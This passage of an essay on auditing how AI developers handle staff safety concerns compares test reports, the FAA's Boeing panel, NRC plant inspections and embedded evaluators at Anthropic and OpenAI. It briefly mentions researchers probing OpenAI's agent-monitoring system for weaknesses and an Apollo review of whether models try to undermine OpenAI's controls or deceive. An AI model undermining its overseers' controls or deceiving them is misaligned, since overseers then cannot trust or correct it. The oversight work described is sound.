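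Most companies answered the questions they received. For 64 of the 638 questions, the company gave no answer within two weeks or closed the case without one. The average first reply took 4.7 days. These figures cover only about 160 companies for each question, because not every company offered a usable written channel.

The answers were less reassuring. Forty-six companies gave a definite reply about the car park without asking for more information, split almost evenly between yes and no. On the invoices, one company wrote of "a form of financial fraud", others saw ordinary cash management, and two referred him to human resources. Opposite answers may both be right, since companies can have different rules, but a count of prompt replies would include every answer as a success, including any wrong ones.

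Soltes did not answer any follow-up questions, so his study does not cover the investigation that would follow a report. Test reports also cannot measure retaliation, because there is no real employee for a manager to punish, and they cannot show whether staff would dare to use a channel that works.

### Testing an AI developer's channel with the board's knowledge

Test reports deceive the people who answer them and take up their time. Soltes's university decided that his project was not research on human subjects because he was studying companies. Its lawyers worried more about fraudulent misrepresentation, so he described things that had not yet happened or might not be misconduct, gave no names, and agreed never to identify the companies. Even so, one company answered the invoice question by saying it had hired outside forensic experts.

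An AI developer can avoid much of this problem by having a board committee approve the test, so that the company has consented even though the individual investigators have not. An outside tester would write the message, and one director would keep a dated copy so that nobody could later mistake it for a real concern. The tester might ask whether it matters that two models have identical scores on a dangerous-capability test. The message should refer to an invented project and accuse no one.

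The tester would record whether the message reached the central log, how long the reply took, and whether the investigator asked for the test log or for the sender's name. At OpenAI, the tester could also see whether Compliance treated the message as misconduct or as a safety concern. The director should end the test before anyone questions a suspect or delays a release.

The board should tell staff that it sometimes tests the reporting channel, and promise never to test the staff themselves. If a company planted a false score to see which engineers reported it, staff would learn that a real problem with a score might be a trap. Investigators should treat every report as real until the director says otherwise, because someone will eventually be tempted to dismiss an awkward concern as a test.

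That temptation limits how many tests a company can run. At a developer with six safety reports a year, four test reports would make up 40% of the total. If the channel failed to answer one report in ten, those four tests would have only a 34% chance of catching a failure, and a 95% chance would take 29 tests. It makes more sense to check links and telephone numbers every month with messages openly labelled as tests, send one realistic message a year, and look for occasional failures in the case files.

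Test reports are also a poor way to check what managers do with concerns, and interviews are better suited to this. A real employee would have to raise the test concern with her manager, and their relationship could suffer when he found out it was a test.

### The expert panel at Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened a panel of experts from government, industry and unions. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, drew on surveys and about 250 interviews, and met employees at six sites. The FAA's *Final report* (2024) lists 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

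The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety, according to Koenig (2024) of the Associated Press. Employees who check the company's aircraft questioned whether they could raise issues without fear of retaliation. Safety training and procedures also kept changing, which confused staff.

The Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, known as unit members, must be able to say no to the company that pays them, much like staff who test models at an AI developer. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a summary of the report, the panel considered the new structure better but thought it still gave opportunities for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing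 furloughs first.

A survey could have shown that unit members were afraid, but probably not that furlough rankings were one reason. An outsider at an AI developer should likewise ask who decides the ratings and share grants of staff who object to a release.

Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common fear is. About 250 is a small sample for a company with well over 100,000 employees, and inspectors usually choose people for what they are likely to know. To learn how common silence is, an evaluator should draw some names at random from the staff list. Suppose 10% of a developer's staff have kept quiet about a safety problem, and half of those would admit it in a private interview. An evaluator who interviewed 40 randomly chosen people would still have a 13% chance of finding no one who admitted it.

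It is hard to say how much has changed at Boeing. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), a statement updated that September, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking the completion of each one. But a company can complete a recommendation, for example by rewriting a procedure, without its staff becoming less afraid. Boeing said that reports to its Speak Up channel rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, compared with a year earlier. However, a door panel had blown out of a 737 in flight that January, so the rise may not mean that staff felt safer. A second round of interviews with the same questions would be better evidence.

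### Inspections of nuclear plants

The NRC, which surveyed its own dissenting staff, has also used routine inspections for decades to check whether workers at the plants it licenses feel free to raise concerns.

A team of inspectors periodically examines how each plant finds and fixes problems. They pick entries from the plant's log and check whether the faults were corrected. They also ask workers whether they would hesitate to raise a safety issue and whether they know of anyone who suffered for doing so, and they review the plant's programme for confidential concerns. The inspectors need the interviews as a second source to interpret a short log.

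The inspectors often conclude that workers are willing to use at least one of the available channels. That standard is weak, because a worker who would go only to the regulator meets it. But the NRC does sometimes find problems. In 2016 it told the operator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that control-room staff did not feel free to raise concerns because they feared retaliation, and required the company to explain how it would fix this.

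The NRC went further at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where workers had faced retaliation. In 1996 it ordered the owner to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent organisation, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee the plan. This arrangement is the closest precedent for an evaluator at an AI developer whose main job is to check how the company treats people who speak up.

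Inspectors based at the plants can also notice things between formal inspections. Federal rules require a plant to give them office space and immediate access, and forbid plant staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived.

### Resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their offices too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company hardware and offices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model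 architectures.

Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access and encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

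OpenAI ran a smaller pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes conditions much tighter than Anthropic's. Someone accompanied the researchers on site, and their devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary of it.

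| | NRC inspectors at nuclear plants | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Access | Immediate, to the whole plant | Similar to the company's risk assessors, with exceptions | Code, documents and some technical staff |
| Redactions | Mainly security and personal details | Narrow, and METR may dispute them publicly | OpenAI's decision, which the evaluators could not disclose independently |
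| Handling of staff concerns | Part of the inspection | Not a named part of the remit | Outside the remit |

Neither arrangement expressly covers how the company handles staff concerns. Anthropic's wording about "practices" is broad enough that METR could look into the subject, but none of the work METR had listed by 5 November, including its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, was about staff concerns. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be the natural place to ask about concerns.

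OpenAI's newer agreements also focus on models. A team of six will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi. This condition protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it would matter a great deal if Apollo's remit grew to include staff concerns. If an engineer told Apollo that her manager had punished her for reporting a concern, Apollo could not publish her account unless OpenAI, the company she was complaining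 about, confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

There is a good case for widening these remits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. A company can learn that its procedures have failed from an engineer's warning about a missing test. An evaluator who examines the testing but not what happened to the warning may miss why nobody fixed the problem.

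### Objections to resident evaluators

CNA reports that some experts doubt the independence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators because the companies choose them. Both companies also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic replies that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing a developer's goodwill probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But it needs a developer's permission to do this work, which gives it a reason to avoid quarrels. That pressure would be weaker if a regulator or a group of companies assigned the evaluators.

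Some critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This is a serious objection to any claim that METR has checked the whole company, but a weaker one to a review of how staff concerns are handled, because one experienced person could read a few dozen case files and interview 40 people in a couple of months.

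The companies can also withdraw access. The White House Accord, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. Expelling a well-known evaluator would be embarrassing, and OpenAI signed new agreements after the October dismissals instead of ending the old relationship. A company could still reduce access gradually by answering requests late or leaving evaluators out of meetings. Apollo has therefore secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would let readers notice such a change.

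Even generous access achieves little if staff are afraid to talk, and Korbak says his former colleagues at OpenAI now are. The Hindustan Times reports that he wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic encourages staff to share information, which is a start, but employees also need to know what happens if they misjudge whether a detail counts as model architecture.

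The rules should list the forbidden subjects and promise that an honest mistake about them will not lead to dismissal. They should let staff meet evaluators without telling a manager. Evaluators who use company laptops need a separate way to arrange these meetings, since the company could probably see who had written to them. SB 53 probably does not protect conversations with outside evaluators, so a developer could promise in writing to treat a concern raised with a resident evaluator as if the employee had raised it through an internal channel.
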